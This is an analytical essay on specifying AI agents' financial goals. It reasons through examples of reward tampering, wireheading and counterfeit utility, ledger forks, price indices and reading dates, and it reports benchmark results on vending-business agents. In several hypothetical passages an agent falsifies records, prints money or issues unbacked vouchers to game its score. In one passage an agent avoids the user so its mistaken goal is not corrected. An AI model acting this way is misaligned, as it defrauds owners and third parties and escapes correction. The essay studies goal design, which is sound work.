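Tampering with inputs works because the reward depends on what the scoring program observes. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) proposed making an agent's utility (the number it tries to maximise) depend on something other than observations. He was responding to Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau's argument about a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent alter its own observations. An agent that maximises observed reward will use the box once it is confident that the box works, because it can then get a perfect reward at every step and can expect less without it.

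In Hibbard's alternative, the agent first infers a model of the world from everything it has done and observed, then computes its utility from the state of the world in that model. Hibbard uses his own dogs as an example. He can't see them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he judges how happy they are from that belief. Watching a film changes what he sees but not what he believes about the dogs. He has a reason to avoid delusions that would stop him from knowing how they are.

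One of the paper's two worked examples shows why such an agent leaves the box alone. The agent can directly observe a switch that keeps its setting for four steps and then resets at random. It scores 1 each time it correctly predicts the real switch's next setting and 0 otherwise. If it watches the switch, it is right on three steps out of four and guesses on the other, averaging 0.75 + 0.125 = 0.875. If it uses the box to overwrite its observations with whatever it likes, it loses track of the real switch and has to guess every time, averaging 0.5.

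Suppose an agent of this kind has a goal about the number in the bank's database. It predicts that faking the screen would leave that number at $580 and make it harder to track, so it has no reason to fake the screen. Hibbard's approach therefore rules out the displayed balance as the agent's goal. But the agent also correctly predicts that the database will hold $1,000,580 after the clerk's error. The stored number is a fact about the world, like the position of the switch, so better observation would only make the agent more certain that the database holds the extra million.

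The approach could also support a goal about the payable balance, since Hibbard lists the debts and earnings of businesses among the things a utility function might refer to. But it is hard to connect the goal to the right part of the model. The agent has to learn its model, so the designer can't point to a particular variable in advance and must write a description for the agent to match. Hibbard accepts that the description may match nothing. With a balance, the greater risk is probably that it matches several variables, because a good model would track what the screen shows, what the database holds and what the bank owes, and these are nearly always equal.

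Everitt and colleagues, who call Hibbard's scheme "belief-based rewards", point out that it solves the problem of false inputs only if the scoring program can interpret the agent's beliefs accurately. Otherwise the agent may be able to reach belief states that the program wrongly scores as success. Hibbard offers two examples instead of a general proof, and notes that in a fully predictable world the agent would have no reason to keep observing once it had learned an accurate model. Banks are not that predictable, so this last limit probably matters little for balances.

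### Counterfeit utility

A more optimistic argument is that a capable agent would reject false credits without being designed to. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that advanced AI systems will try to protect their utility functions, and the ways they measure utility, from corruption. He called the danger "counterfeit utility".

*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), which covers the same ideas, describes a chess-playing robot with an internal register that counts its wins. If the robot's goal is to make the register as large as possible, it can keep adding to the register without playing chess. Adding to the register doesn't help a robot whose goal is to win games. That robot would have good reason to protect the register from false counts, since it may use the register to judge which openings work.

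In a 2008 online argument about an AI told to pursue dollars or oil, one participant replied that the agent will use its current goal to decide what is counterfeit. If that goal isn't what its designer wanted, the agent's guarding against counterfeits doesn't help. The reply seems right, and it is consistent with Omohundro's example, in which the outcome depends on which of the two goals the robot has.

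The grid with the adjustable weights shows the same thing. Everitt and colleagues consider an agent that judges future events by its present scoring program and takes into account that changing the program would change its later behaviour. This agent leaves the weights alone, avoids the user, who would correct them, and gathers rocks. It protects its goal, as Omohundro predicted, but that goal was mistaken from the start. A variant that plans as if its scoring program will never change has no reason to avoid the user, so it is corrected and gathers diamonds. Resistance to correction therefore depends on how the agent plans as well as on its goal.

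In the case of the $500 account, an agent that wants a high payable balance would see the clerk's million-dollar credit as counterfeit. It might well ask the bank about it, because being wrong about how much it can spend would lead to bad decisions. An agent that wants a high stored balance would be just as careful about fake screens and faulty apps, but it would accept the credit as genuine.

### Copies, migrations and splits

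A goal about one ledger also has to define what counts as that ledger over time. People rarely have to think about this with a bank, because the bank decides which of its databases to use. An agent with a precisely defined goal might need a more exact definition.

Copies are the simplest case. A bank's database and its backup hold identical entries, so you can't tell from the contents which one is the ledger. You can't tell from the software either, because the same code can run test networks, private chains and clones under the same rules, as Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2016) noted in *Onward from the Hard Fork*. An agent could start a private copy of Ethereum, credit itself with any amount and have a balance that was valid under that copy's rules. Hardly anyone would call this its Ethereum balance, because other people don't treat the private copy as the record of what they own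 and owe.

A migration can separate a ledger's rules from its entries. Paxos built the PYUSD program in two parts so that it can replace most of the rules without moving the token's address or balances. A bank that moves to a new computer system instead copies its balances there and keeps the old database as an archive. If the agent's goal referred to the old database, the agent would go on caring about a number that nobody used. If the bank corrected an unbacked million only in the new system, the old entry would still satisfy that goal for as long as the archive lasted.

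When a ledger splits, both resulting ledgers can have a good claim to be the original. Ethereum split this way in July 2016, after an attacker exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund run by a program on the blockchain. No one had the authority to return the money. A group of friendly hackers used a similar exploit to move some of the ether (Ethereum's currency) out of the attacker's reach, and Ethereum's developers then lobbied for a change to the ledger (Fortune, 2016).

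The change took effect on 20 July at block 1,920,000 and moved about 12 million ether into a contract from which The DAO's investors could withdraw their money. Buterin (2016) wrote in *Hard Fork Completed* that the ether came from the friendly hackers' contracts as well as the attacker's, though Fortune described all of it as coming from the hackers' accounts. Buterin called the move an "irregular state change" because it was not an ordinary transaction under the existing rules. About 85% of miners, whose computers added the new blocks, accepted the change.

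Others kept the old rules, under which the attacker still had the ether. Their chain became known as Ethereum Classic, with a currency called ETC, while the changed chain kept the name Ethereum and the symbol ETH. The two have the same history up to the split. The Ethereum Classic Declaration of Independence claims that Ethereum Classic continues the original blockchain. The Ethereum Foundation backed the changed chain, citing a vote among holders and the choices of the developers who built on Ethereum. Ethereum Classic has the stronger claim to be the original ledger if a ledger's identity depends on its rules, but the Foundation's chain does if identity depends on what most users treat as the record.

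Anyone with 100 ether before the split had 100 ETH and 100 ETC after it. At first, a person who spent 10 ETH might lose 10 ETC as well, because both chains accepted transactions in the same format and someone could copy a payment from one chain and repeat it on the other. Buterin advised people who wanted to use their ETC to move it to a separate account first.

Suppose an agent was told in June 2016 to "maximise your ether balance on Ethereum". If it held 100 ether before the split and both chains counted, it would have 200 afterwards, although nobody had paid anything in. The choice of chain would matter even more if the agent held the ether taken from The DAO, because that balance was gone on one chain and intact on the other.

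## What changes if the goal is purchasing power instead of a number?

An agent told to maximise its number of coins would have doubled its score when Ethereum split, but its owner would not have become twice as rich, because coins on the Ethereum Classic chain sold for a fraction of the price of coins on the Ethereum chain. A purchasing-power goal would account for this price difference, because it is defined by the goods and services the agent could obtain.

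### Four ways to count one balance

The nominal balance is the plain number of currency units. In the $500 account it is $560 at closing on day 3.

Economists define the real balance as the nominal balance divided by a price index. A price index tracks the cost of a basket of ordinary goods relative to a base date, when the index is usually set at 100. If the index rises to 125, then $560 buys what $448 bought on the base date.

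You can also count a balance in a commodity, such as grams of gold or barrels of oil, by dividing the nominal balance by the commodity's price.

Obtainable goods are what the agent could get with the account as it stands. They depend on whether the bank would let the payment through, whether sellers would accept it, and how far prices would rise as the agent bought more, so they can't be calculated with a single division.

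The difference matters on day 4 of the $500 account, when the clerk's mistaken million appears. Suppose gold costs $100 a gram and the price index hasn't moved.

| | Day 3 | Day 4, with the mistaken million |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal balance | $560 | $1,000,580 |
| Balance divided by the price index | $560 | $1,000,580 |
| Balance in gold | 5.6 grams | 10,005.8 grams |
| Goods the shop could really obtain | $560 worth | $580 worth, plus anything it could buy with the million and keep |

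An error in one account doesn't change the price of bread or gold, so dividing by either price leaves the false million in place. Adjusting for inflation converts money to "real" value by correcting for changes in what a dollar buys, so it can't remove dollars that the bank never owed. The result differs only in the last row, and even there the false million may still count to some extent.

An unspecified unit also lets the agent raise its score easily. If the instruction is to maximise "the number in the account", the agent can exchange its $500 for tens of thousands of yen, or ask the bank to report in cents. Bithumb's employee accidentally made a similar switch, from won to bitcoins.

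### When the number rises and the goods shrink

Zimbabwe in 2008 shows how far a nominal balance can diverge from what it buys. The last official inflation figure, for July, was 231 million per cent a year. On 1 August the central bank replaced every 10 billion old dollars with one new dollar. Every balance in Zimbabwean dollars fell by 99.99999999%, but this made nobody poorer, because prices fell by the same factor. An agent with a nominal goal would still have had a reason to prevent the reform.

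Prices kept rising, and the economist Steve Hanke estimated that by mid-November they were doubling about once a day. Seven doublings multiply prices by 128, so an agent that doubled its balance in a week would have had an excellent nominal score, but its balance would have bought only a sixty-fourth as much as at the start.

Zimbabwe also shows that a real balance can differ from the goods its holder can obtain, even when every entry is correct. Banks limited daily cash withdrawals, at times to an amount that barely bought a loaf of bread. Dividing a large balance by an accurate price index could therefore give a quantity of food that the customer couldn't withdraw enough cash to buy.

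### The dollar maximiser and the oil bank

In the same month as Zimbabwe's reform, commenters on Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Magical Categories* (2008) argued about whether an AI could safely be told to maximise dollars. Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, was criticising an early proposal by Bill Hibbard, whose later work on goals defined over a model of the world is discussed above, to use smiling human faces to teach an AI to value happiness. Yudkowsky thought a sufficiently powerful AI might instead fill the universe with microscopic smiley faces, because nothing in its training examples would have ruled them out. He called a word like "good" or "happy" a magical category when designers expect it to specify all the behaviour they want without having worked out what it includes and excludes.

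Tim Tyler, a reader who runs a website on machine intelligence, thought money avoided this problem. He commented that people were far more likely to build early AIs to maximise a company's worth than to maximise happiness, and that a utility function measured in dollars "seems fairly unambiguous". He later expanded one of his comments into an essay, *The Awakening Marketplace*, which describes money as a way humans have already developed to represent utility.

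Another commenter replied with little more than a link to an article on hyperinflation. Tyler then changed the unit, writing that wealth measures access to resources, so anyone who distrusts a currency can convert to gold, silver or barrels of oil. He also wrote that wealth, unlike happiness, was easy to measure and hard to counterfeit.

The critic then argued that an AI that wants as many US dollars as possible could do far better by taking control of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, than by any kind of commerce. It could then issue notes with a face value of 3^^^3 dollars (a tower of exponents made of more than seven trillion 3s). If the goal defined dollars as whatever the Federal Reserve issued, the AI would need to preserve only as much of the Federal Reserve as the definition required.

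The critic also argued that changing to oil would not help. The AI could set up an oil bank and issue vouchers, each convertible into one barrel, for far more oil than it had in its tanks. It would then hold 3^^^3 units of account, each "convertible to a barrel of oil".

Tyler answered that such vouchers would be worthless because nobody could redeem them in the market, and that everyone, including the AI, would realise this. He called the objection the wirehead fallacy in economic terms, and cited Omohundro's claim that AIs will try to prevent counterfeit utility. In *The Wirehead Problem*, Tyler explains that a wirehead is an agent that short-circuits its own reward system to get the pleasant sensation without doing anything useful.

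The critic first replied that the oil bank would exchange any particular voucher for a barrel. If the goal is defined by valuing each item separately, then each voucher is worth the price of a barrel, and the total is the sum of those prices. People often value the gold in Fort Knox, the US government's main gold store, in the same way, multiplying the market price per ounce by the number of ounces, though nobody could sell it all without making the price collapse. The critic also replied that none of this was wireheading, because the AI would not have touched any internal reward counter. It would have a goal that did not specify what its designers wanted.

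The critic also argued that defining wealth precisely would require a huge number of judgements about value. For example, nobody can make a new original Van Gogh, so a basket of goods that included one might have no meaningful price.

Tyler wasn't persuaded. He said he had meant actual access to resources, not a counter that represented it. The number of grams of gold you could buy would work pretty well as a measure, and a more careful designer could use a portfolio of chemical elements, space and energy, weighted by expected needs. The exact weights would matter little, since someone who ended up with slightly too much gold would still be a billionaire.

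#### Which points survive

The phrase "measured in dollars" in Tyler's original claim was ambiguous. Within a few comments he had moved from dollars to dollars converted into a commodity, and then to real access to resources. These are three different goals, and the difference matters because an unlimited supply of printed dollars would satisfy the first while adding little to the third.

His final definition is much better, and it answers the extreme form of the objection about the Federal Reserve. A note for 3^^^3 dollars buys nothing if everyone can see that the issuer will print any amount. But neither side pointed out that an agent with a purchasing-power goal can still gain from printing, up to a limit. Suppose a small economy has $1 million, which buys a million loaves at $1 each. If the agent prints another $1 million and prices double, its new money buys 500,000 loaves. If it prints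 $9 million and prices rise tenfold, its new money buys 900,000. The agent takes this purchasing power from everyone else who holds the currency. It can never get more than the million loaves, and in practice sellers would abandon the currency long before then, as sellers in Zimbabwe did. Still, the agent would have good reason to print some money.

The oil bank can satisfy a goal that multiplies the number of vouchers by the price of one barrel, but not a goal about barrels the agent could really obtain. If the bank has 1,000 barrels and issues a million vouchers, at $80 a barrel the vouchers count as $80 million under the first goal, while the oil is worth $80,000. Tyler was right that nobody would accept 3^^^3 vouchers, but he was too confident in saying that everyone would notice the excess, since this depends on its size. An oil bank with twice as many vouchers as barrels might run for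 years if few people redeemed them. Buyers on Bithumb paid real won for entries in a ledger that listed about 14 times as many bitcoins as the exchange held.

The critic has the better case on wireheading, even under Tyler's own definition, because the vouchers don't short-circuit anything inside the agent. Tyler's appeal to counterfeit utility also fails, because an agent whose goal multiplies vouchers by prices would treat the vouchers as genuine, as would the chess robot whose goal is a high register value.

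Tyler's claim that rough measures suffice is probably true for a person who will later use their own judgement to spend the money. It is weaker for an agent that optimises hard. Suppose the agent's score counts each gram of gold as 100 points and each tonne of wheat as 250, matching their dollar prices when the goal was written. If gold later rises to $200 a gram, the agent can sell a gram, losing 100 points, and buy $200 of wheat, gaining 200. It will sell all its gold, and later price changes will keep pushing it to hold only gold or only wheat. A score that counted complete baskets, each with one gram of gold and one tonne of wheat, would prevent this. Tyler may have meant something similar by expected needs.

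Even a good basket leaves out most of what people care about. Scott Alexander, then commenting as Yvain, replied to Tyler that an AI told to accumulate resources might cut down every tree for lumber and turn every animal into oil, even after technology had made lumber and oil unnecessary. If the designer found a clever way to value all products by what people wanted, the AI might still make a product that caused cancer, because it didn't know that people would mind. Alexander concluded that the AI would have to know what we want at least as well as we do. In that case, we could leave wealth out and ask it to do what we want.

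That is a serious objection to making purchasing power the only goal of a very capable AI. It is weaker for a shop agent with limited powers, and it doesn't affect the narrower question of whether purchasing power is a better unit than dollars. On that question, the Fort Knox example is the most useful part of the exchange, because all the gold in it is real.

### What a million units would fetch

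Fort Knox holds about 147 million ounces of gold. The US Treasury records it at $42.22 an ounce, a price fixed by law, for a total of $6.2 billion. At the market price in August 2008, about $830 an ounce, it was worth roughly $120 billion. Neither figure is what the government could have raised by selling it, because the hoard equaled nearly two years of the world's mine output and selling that much would have lowered the price.

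The fall in price that a seller causes by selling is called price impact. A simple example shows how large the effect can be. Say the first unit of some asset sells for $100, and the price falls in a straight line to zero as buyers take 1,000 units. After *q* units the price is 100 − 0.1*q* dollars. If the seller gets the full going price for each unit on the way down, the total raised is the area under that line:

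100*q* − 0.05*q*²

Selling all 1,000 units raises $100,000 − $50,000, or $50,000. A holder of a million units can't raise more than that, because nobody will pay for the other 999,000.

| Units held | Value at the $100 market price | Most the holder could raise |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $10,000 | $9,500 |
| 500 | $50,000 | $37,500 |
| 1,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| 1,000,000 | $100,000,000 | $50,000 |

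The usual way to value a holding is to multiply the number of units by the last price. This works well in the top row, where it overstates the proceeds by only about 5%, but in the bottom row it overstates them by a factor of 2,000. Ordinary investors rarely notice the problem because their holdings are small compared with the market. An agent that maximises this value will be drawn to large holdings of thinly traded assets, where the figure is least reliable.

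The $50,000 is a high estimate. If the seller had to charge every buyer the same price, the most it could earn would be $25,000, by selling 500 units at $50 each. Buyers would probably also offer less if they knew that another 999,000 units existed. But the example assumes that demand never recovers. If 1,000 new buyers with the same range of offers came every day, the seller could sell the million units over about three years for $50 million. So the amount an agent "could obtain" also depends on how much time it has to sell.

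Bithumb is a real but messier example. The winners sold less than 0.3% of the bitcoins credited to them by mistake before the price there fell by 17%. Panic selling by other customers contributed, so the fall doesn't reflect the winners' sales alone. Still, it suggests that nobody could have sold the whole amount on Bithumb for anything near its market value, even if every coin had existed.

Exchanging money for other money in the same currency has no price impact. *Liquidity As Information*, an essay on the economics blog Interfluidity, gives the example of someone desperate to sell a vast number of $10 bills. If one buyer offers $9.999 each, another will offer $9.9995 to take the easy profit, and the price will return to $10 almost at once. A bank will accept a hundred thousand of the bills as a deposit and credit the seller with exactly $1 million.

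A bank balance seems like a solid measure because a million dollars is worth exactly a million dollars, in dollars, but a large enough purchase of goods uses up the cheap supply and drives up the price. This effect is negligible for ordinary shopping, but it would not have been for the 300 trillion tokens that Paxos minted by mistake. Even if a real dollar had backed each token, they could not have bought $300 trillion worth of goods, because the world doesn't produce that much in a year.

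### A price index is one more record

Dividing the balance by a price index adjusts for inflation and redenomination, but in practice the index is a number that a statistical office publishes after collecting and weighting prices. The goal therefore refers to two records instead of one, and an agent can raise its score through either. If somebody changes the published index from 100 to 1, a $560 balance becomes $56,000 in base-date prices without any error by the bank.

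Governments have had reasons to do something similar on a smaller scale. From 2007, Argentina's statistical office published inflation figures that few economists believed. The economist Alberto Cavallo collected prices from supermarket websites and found that inflation was nearly three times the official rate. Part of the government's debt was linked to the official index, so understating inflation reduced what it had to pay bondholders. In 2013 the International Monetary Fund censured Argentina over its statistics. A bondholder who used the official index to measure the real value of their savings would have thought the savings were keeping up with prices when they were falling behind.

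Statistics offices also make honest mistakes. Britain's Office for National Statistics overstated inflation for April 2025 by 0.1 percentage points because it had received faulty data on vehicle tax. It explained the error but did not revise the published figure. An index-linked goal would therefore have been adjusted using a figure that the office knew was slightly too high.

Sometimes the official price index is missing. The United States never published a consumer price index for October 2025 because a government shutdown had stopped price collection. Zimbabwe's official figures stopped after July 2008, so Hanke had to estimate inflation from the share price of a company that traded in both Harare and London. An agent told to use "the official index" would have had no defined score in either case, and its choice of substitute would have affected the result.

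One response is to make the index harder to falsify, for example by averaging several sources or having the agent's owner check prices independently. This would catch many errors. But however many checks are added, the goal would still refer to some final record, so an agent able to falsify all the sources would still have reason to do so.

A purchasing-power goal removes the incentive to falsify records only if it refers to the goods themselves. An agent that wants to be able to get bread will use price indices, quotes and bank statements as evidence of how much bread it can get. Falsifying an index would not get it any more bread, and would leave it with worse information about what to buy. Hibbard's agent leaves the delusion box alone for the same reason.

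A goal about goods is harder to write than a goal about an index. The designer has to decide which goods count and in what proportions, and the agent may tamper with somebody's stock records if its model doesn't distinguish a loaf from the record of a loaf. The words "could obtain" add another difficulty because they cover purchases the agent may never make. Anyone can read a bank balance, but you can only estimate what it would buy unless you spend it. A small test purchase shows whether the account works and what one loaf costs, but not whether the seller has 10,000 more.

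The owner must also specify how the agent may obtain goods. An agent that could get away with shoplifting could obtain more goods than its balance would buy. Likewise, if the shop could spend $50,000 of the clerk's mistaken million and keep the goods, it could obtain $50,580 worth of goods on day 4. A purchasing-power goal therefore counts unbacked entries to the extent that the agent could exchange them for something and keep it, which includes whatever the bank could not later recover. To exclude these entries altogether, the owner would need to count only goods the agent could obtain with money it was entitled to.

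### Why thieves need a cash-out

Most people who steal money want purchasing power. They want a number in an account only because of what it will buy. A thief who has arranged a false credit still has to cash out by turning the entry into goods, or into money that others will accept and that is hard to take back.

Many people and institutions can make it harder for a thief to spend stolen money. To move it to another bank, the first bank needs reserves to send, and it may hold a payment that looks unusual. The receiving bank may ask questions or freeze the account. A seller of something expensive may ask who the buyer is and wait until the payment is final before delivering. If the thief sells a large holding of some asset, the price falls. The victim may also notice the loss and alert everyone else. Any of these checks can fail, but the thief has to get past most of them to cash out.

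The theft from Bangladesh's central bank in February 2016 shows how much can be lost along the way. Bangladesh Bank kept some of its reserves in an account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Thieves, whom US prosecutors later identified as North Korean hackers, sent the New York Fed 35 fraudulent payment orders in Bangladesh Bank's name, totaling about $951 million.

The New York Fed carried out five of the 35 orders, worth $101 million, and did not pay the other 30, partly because of luck. An address in some of the orders contained the word "Jupiter", which was also the name of an unrelated business on a sanctions list, and the match prompted a closer look. One of the five payments, $20 million, went to Sri Lanka, where a misspelt name made a bank suspicious and the money was returned. The remaining $81 million reached accounts at a bank in the Philippines, and most of it then disappeared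 through casinos. By the end of 2016 Bangladesh had recovered about $15 million of that.

| | Amount | Share of the sum ordered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered | $951 million | 100% |
| Paid out by New York | $101 million | 11% |
| Reached the Philippines | $81 million | 9% |
| Still missing at the end of 2016 | about $66 million | 7% |

The thieves probably kept less than $66 million, since others who handled the money likely took a share. The obstacles prevented more than nine-tenths of the attempted theft, but they were far from sufficient, because it was still one of the largest bank thefts in history.

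Bangladesh Bank's account held real dollars, and the New York Fed could have paid out all $951 million. A thief with an unbacked entry would face the same obstacles plus one more, because the bank that posted the entry would have no matching asset to send. In that respect, cashing out a million dollars credited by a clerk's mistake would be harder than the Bangladesh case suggests.

Suppose an agent had wanted only the highest possible stored balance in one of the accounts in the Philippines. It would have succeeded as soon as the bank credited the money, and would have had no use for the casinos. It could also have avoided the New York Fed, and all the checks on payments between banks, by typing a false entry into the Philippine bank's own books. Of the four meanings of a balance in a named ledger, only the payable balance would have required anyone to be able to pay.

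If an agent's goal is a number in a named ledger, banks lose most of the protection they get from stolen money being hard to spend. Many of their controls apply when money leaves an account, since that is when a human thief benefits. An agent whose goal is only the number may never trigger them. It has no reason to hire accomplices, find buyers or keep the amount small enough to spend unnoticed, and it could try to set the balance to the largest value the field can hold.

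The harm is also likely to be different. A false balance that nobody spends may do the bank little harm beyond the work of correcting it, provided that no one else relies on the figure before then. An agent with a purchasing-power goal would face more obstacles and so be easier to deter, but if it succeeded, somebody would lose real money or goods.

Changing the unit from dollars to goods makes most unbacked entries worth much less to the agent, because they are hard to spend. But they can still be worth something. In the $500 account, the mistaken million is there at closing on days 4 and 5, so an agent with a purchasing-power goal would have some reason to spend it before day 6.

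## What difference does it make when the balance is read?

Timing also matters when every entry is sound and permanent, because two shops can earn the same amount by the same date and get different scores if one earned it sooner. The version of the $500 account without the mistaken credit shows this.

### The formulas

Let *b*(*t*) be the balance at closing on day *t*, and let *T* be the last day of the run. In the honest account, *b*(*t*) = 500 + 20*t* and *T* = 10.

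| Goal | Formula | Honest $500 account |
|---|---|---|
| Balance at a fixed moment *s* | *b*(*s*) | $600, if *s* is day 5 |
| Peak reading | the largest *b*(*t*) | $700 |
| Final balance | *b*(*T*) | $700 |
| Time-integrated balance | *b*(1) + *b*(2) + … + *b*(*T*) | 6,100 dollar-days |
| Average balance | the same sum divided by *T* | $610 |
| Discounted sum | γ*b*(1) + γ²*b*(2) + … + γ^*T* *b*(*T*) | about 3,476, if γ is 0.9 |

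A dollar-day is one dollar held for one day. Banks in effect use this unit to calculate simple interest. At 0.01% a day, 6,100 dollar-days earn 61 cents. For a balance that changes during the day, the sum becomes an integral, the area under the curve of *b*(*t*) from 0 to *T*. If the $20 arrived evenly through each day, that area would be 6,000 dollar-days, less than the sum of the closing balances because each day's balance is highest at closing.

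The total and the average rank plans in the same order when the run's length is fixed. The rankings can differ if the agent can end the run early. If a shop has held $1,000 all summer and expects to hold $800 all winter, staying open adds 800 dollar-days to the total every day but lowers the average.

Discounting makes later balances count for less. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a dollar in the account on day 1 counts as 90 cents and a dollar in the account on day 10 counts as about 35 cents.

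An owner can also get the effect of an average from one reading, by checking the account on a day drawn at random that the agent can't predict. The expected reading is then the average of all ten closing balances, so the agent has the same reasons for acting as it would have if the owner had asked for the average.

### What each reading rewards

A final balance counts each dollar once, whenever it came in, while a time-integrated balance counts it once for every daily closing it is in the account. The $20 from day 1 is there for ten closings and adds 200 dollar-days. The $20 from day 10 is there for one closing and adds only 20.

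To see how much this changes an agent's choices, suppose the shop can do one of three things on top of its ordinary trade:

- On day 1 it can pay $100 for a card reader that brings in an extra $15 a day from day 3.
- On day 1 it can borrow $1,000, which it must repay with $50 interest on day 10, before closing.
- After closing on day 9, it can stake its whole $680 on a fair coin toss. If it wins, it gains $200. If it loses, it loses the $680.

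| | Day 5 balance | Peak | Final balance | Average balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trade only | $600 | $700 | $700 | $610 |
| Card reader | $545 | $720 | $720 | $564 |
| Loan | $1,600 | $1,680 | $650 | $1,505 |
| Coin toss (expected values) | $600 | $790 | $460 | $586 |

An agent scored on its final balance should buy the card reader, which has paid for itself by day 9. An agent scored on its average balance should not buy it in a run this short, because the $100 lowers the early closing balances and the extra sales come too late to make up for it. The reader would be worth buying for the average if the run lasted at least 17 days. In general, scoring on the final balance rewards early investment that pays off before the end, while scoring on the average rewards getting money in early and keeping it.

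*SidConArena* (Feng, Chen and He, 2026) gave language models a goal of the first kind. The models traded resources, ran production and bid for long-term assets over a fixed number of rounds, and the goal was the undiscounted value of the agent's resources at the last step. To do well, an agent must spend resources early on assets that produce more later, so its holdings may have to fall before they rise. Because the final value gives little guidance in the middle of the game, the framework also estimates a position's value by adding the expected future output of the agent's assets to its current holdings. Feng and colleagues found that the stronger models did better overall, but the agents were still limited in planning investments over many rounds.

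The loan in the table makes the owner $50 poorer, and an agent scored on its final balance would refuse it. An agent scored on its average or peak balance would take it, because the borrowed money stays in the account for nine closings. An agent scored on its final balance could still raise its score with the last-afternoon loan described earlier. Subtracting debts from the score would remove both problems.

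An agent scored on its final balance should stop reordering as the end of the run approaches and sell its remaining stock at almost any price, because an unsold can adds nothing to a bank balance. An agent scored on its average balance has a reason to cut prices from the start. If it can sell a can for $1.50 on day 1 or $2 on day 4, it should take the lower price, because the early sale adds 15 dollar-days and the later one adds 14.

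The coin toss is a bad bet by any ordinary standard, but the peak reading makes it attractive because the best moment is picked in hindsight. If the shop wins, it ends the run with $900. If it loses, its peak is still the $680 it reached on day 9, only $20 less than it would have reached by trading on. An agent that instead had to call for the reading during the run could get $700 by waiting until day 10, and would gain nothing by tossing the coin first.

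A peak reading also gives the agent no reason to keep the money once the peak has passed. Suppose the shop pays $300 in rent on day 9, its balance falls from $660 to $380, and ordinary trade can only bring it back to $400 by the end of the run. After paying the rent, the agent could leave the machine empty or give the money away without lowering its score. The same is true of a fixed reading on day 5 once day 5 is over, and of a final balance or an average once the run has ended. None of these goals rewards the agent for leaving the business in good shape afterward.

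### One simulated year, scored two ways

In some tests of real models, the final score differs greatly from the average. *AHABENCH* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes a simulated vending business inspired by Vending-Bench. The model orders stock, reads suppliers' messages, fills the machine, sets prices, collects cash and moves time forward. For each decision, it gets a fresh request with the current state of the business and summaries of at most eight recent steps. A run lasts 365 days unless the model goes bankrupt (a net loss of $500) or goes 20 days without a successful order.

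Each model had five runs. For each one, Cheng and colleagues recorded the final profit and the average over all 365 days of the profit made so far. This is an average of cumulative profit and not of the bank balance, but it treats time in the same way. If a run ended early, they carried its last figure forward to the end of the year. They gave these results for four models in a version of the business without refunds, phishing or machine faults:

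| Model | Final profit | Average profit over the year | Largest fall from an earlier high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $5,530 | $2,634 | $742 |
| GPT-5.4 | $2,643 | $1,237 | $125 |
| Kimi K2.6 | $1,972 | $1,192 | $728 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | $495 | −$10 | $702 |

If a business earned the same amount every day, its cumulative profit would average about half its final profit. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 are close to that, at 48% and 47%. Kimi K2.6 is at 60%, because more of its profit came early.

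GPT-5.4 finished with a third more profit than Kimi K2.6, but its average over the year's readings was only 4% higher. Over the last 90 days, GPT-5.4 earned $7.67 a day and Kimi K2.6 earned $2.86, down from $5.89 in the first 90. In the records, Kimi K2.6 waited more and restocked less as its earnings fell. An average mostly misses such a decline because money not earned in December lowers only a few of the year's readings. An owner who planned to keep the business going would probably care a great deal about the decline.

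Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro's five runs ended the year with a mean profit of $495, but their balance averaged over the year was slightly negative. The model kept trying to buy or stock products that didn't fit the machine's small slots. Three runs eventually found a workable way to stock the machine and recovered, and the other two went bankrupt. Cheng and colleagues attribute the negative average to the late recovery, but the bankrupt runs must also have contributed, since each was counted as about $500 down on every remaining day. The bankrupt runs also lower the year-end mean. If they ended at about −$500 each, the other three must have averaged a profit of nearly $1,160.

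The four models rank in the same order on both measures, so the choice of reading changed only the gaps between them. Five runs per model is also a small sample. In a harder version of the business with faults and phishing, Kimi K2.6 made $747 and GPT-5.4 made $338, but both uncertainty ranges included a loss.

The researchers also computed these averages afterwards rather than giving them to the agents as goals, so we can't tell from the results whether a model told to maximise its average would have invested less or sold its stock sooner. Banks are a better source of evidence on how a known reading date changes behaviour.

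### Banks at the reporting date

Regulators require the world's most important banks to fund themselves with extra capital, because the failure of one could damage the whole financial system. An international framework sets the amount. Each bank reports 13 indicators of its size and connections, which regulators combine into a score. The scores fall into wide bands, and moving up a band raises the requirement by 0.5% to 1% of the bank's risk-weighted assets. Under the rules that researchers have studied, banks report the indicators as they stand at the end of the business year.

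A bank near the top of a band therefore has a reason to shrink in late December and grow again in January, a practice called window dressing. Like the shop agent, the bank gains by changing its figure on a date it knows in advance, though it wants a low figure and the agent wants a high one.

Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik (2021), in *Is window dressing by banks systemically important*, studied the practice among banks in the European Union. Investment Executive reported their finding that banks appeared to cut their derivatives positions temporarily at the end of the year, which may have spared some of them stricter regulation. But a dip in December doesn't prove that the rules caused it, since markets may be quiet then anyway.

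Naylor, Corrias and Welz, in *Arbitraging the G-SIB framework*, tried to separate the two explanations with quarterly data on 70 large banks from 2010 to 2022. They compared banks just below a threshold, which had the most to gain from a lower score, with banks above or far from one. The two groups behaved similarly at year-end before the extra capital requirements began to apply in 2016. Afterwards, those just below a threshold cut their derivatives significantly more than the others.

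The year-end dip in derivatives was just under €70 trillion, and Naylor and colleagues estimate that the rules caused about €30 trillion of it. These are notional amounts, the face values that banks use to calculate payments on the contracts, so the money at stake is far smaller. Still, €30 trillion was around 3% to 5% of the global total. Naylor and colleagues were more cautious about repos, a form of short-term borrowing against securities, because those results depended more on each bank's type of business.

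The remaining dip suggests that banks have other reasons to shrink in December, and in some countries they did so before 2016. But the comparison between the two groups is good evidence that a single reading date can change what large organisations do, not only how they describe it. Window dressing also makes markets more volatile and gives clients less access to them at the end of the year. Because each bank's score depends on its share of global activity, cuts by a few banks can change the requirements for all of them.

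In March 2024, the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, proposed using averages over the year instead of year-end values. This should help if, for example, a bank normally has €100 billion of some activity but can cut it to €80 billion for only a week at a time.

| | Year-end reading | Average of four quarter-ends | Average of all 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cuts | €100 billion | €100 billion | €100 billion |
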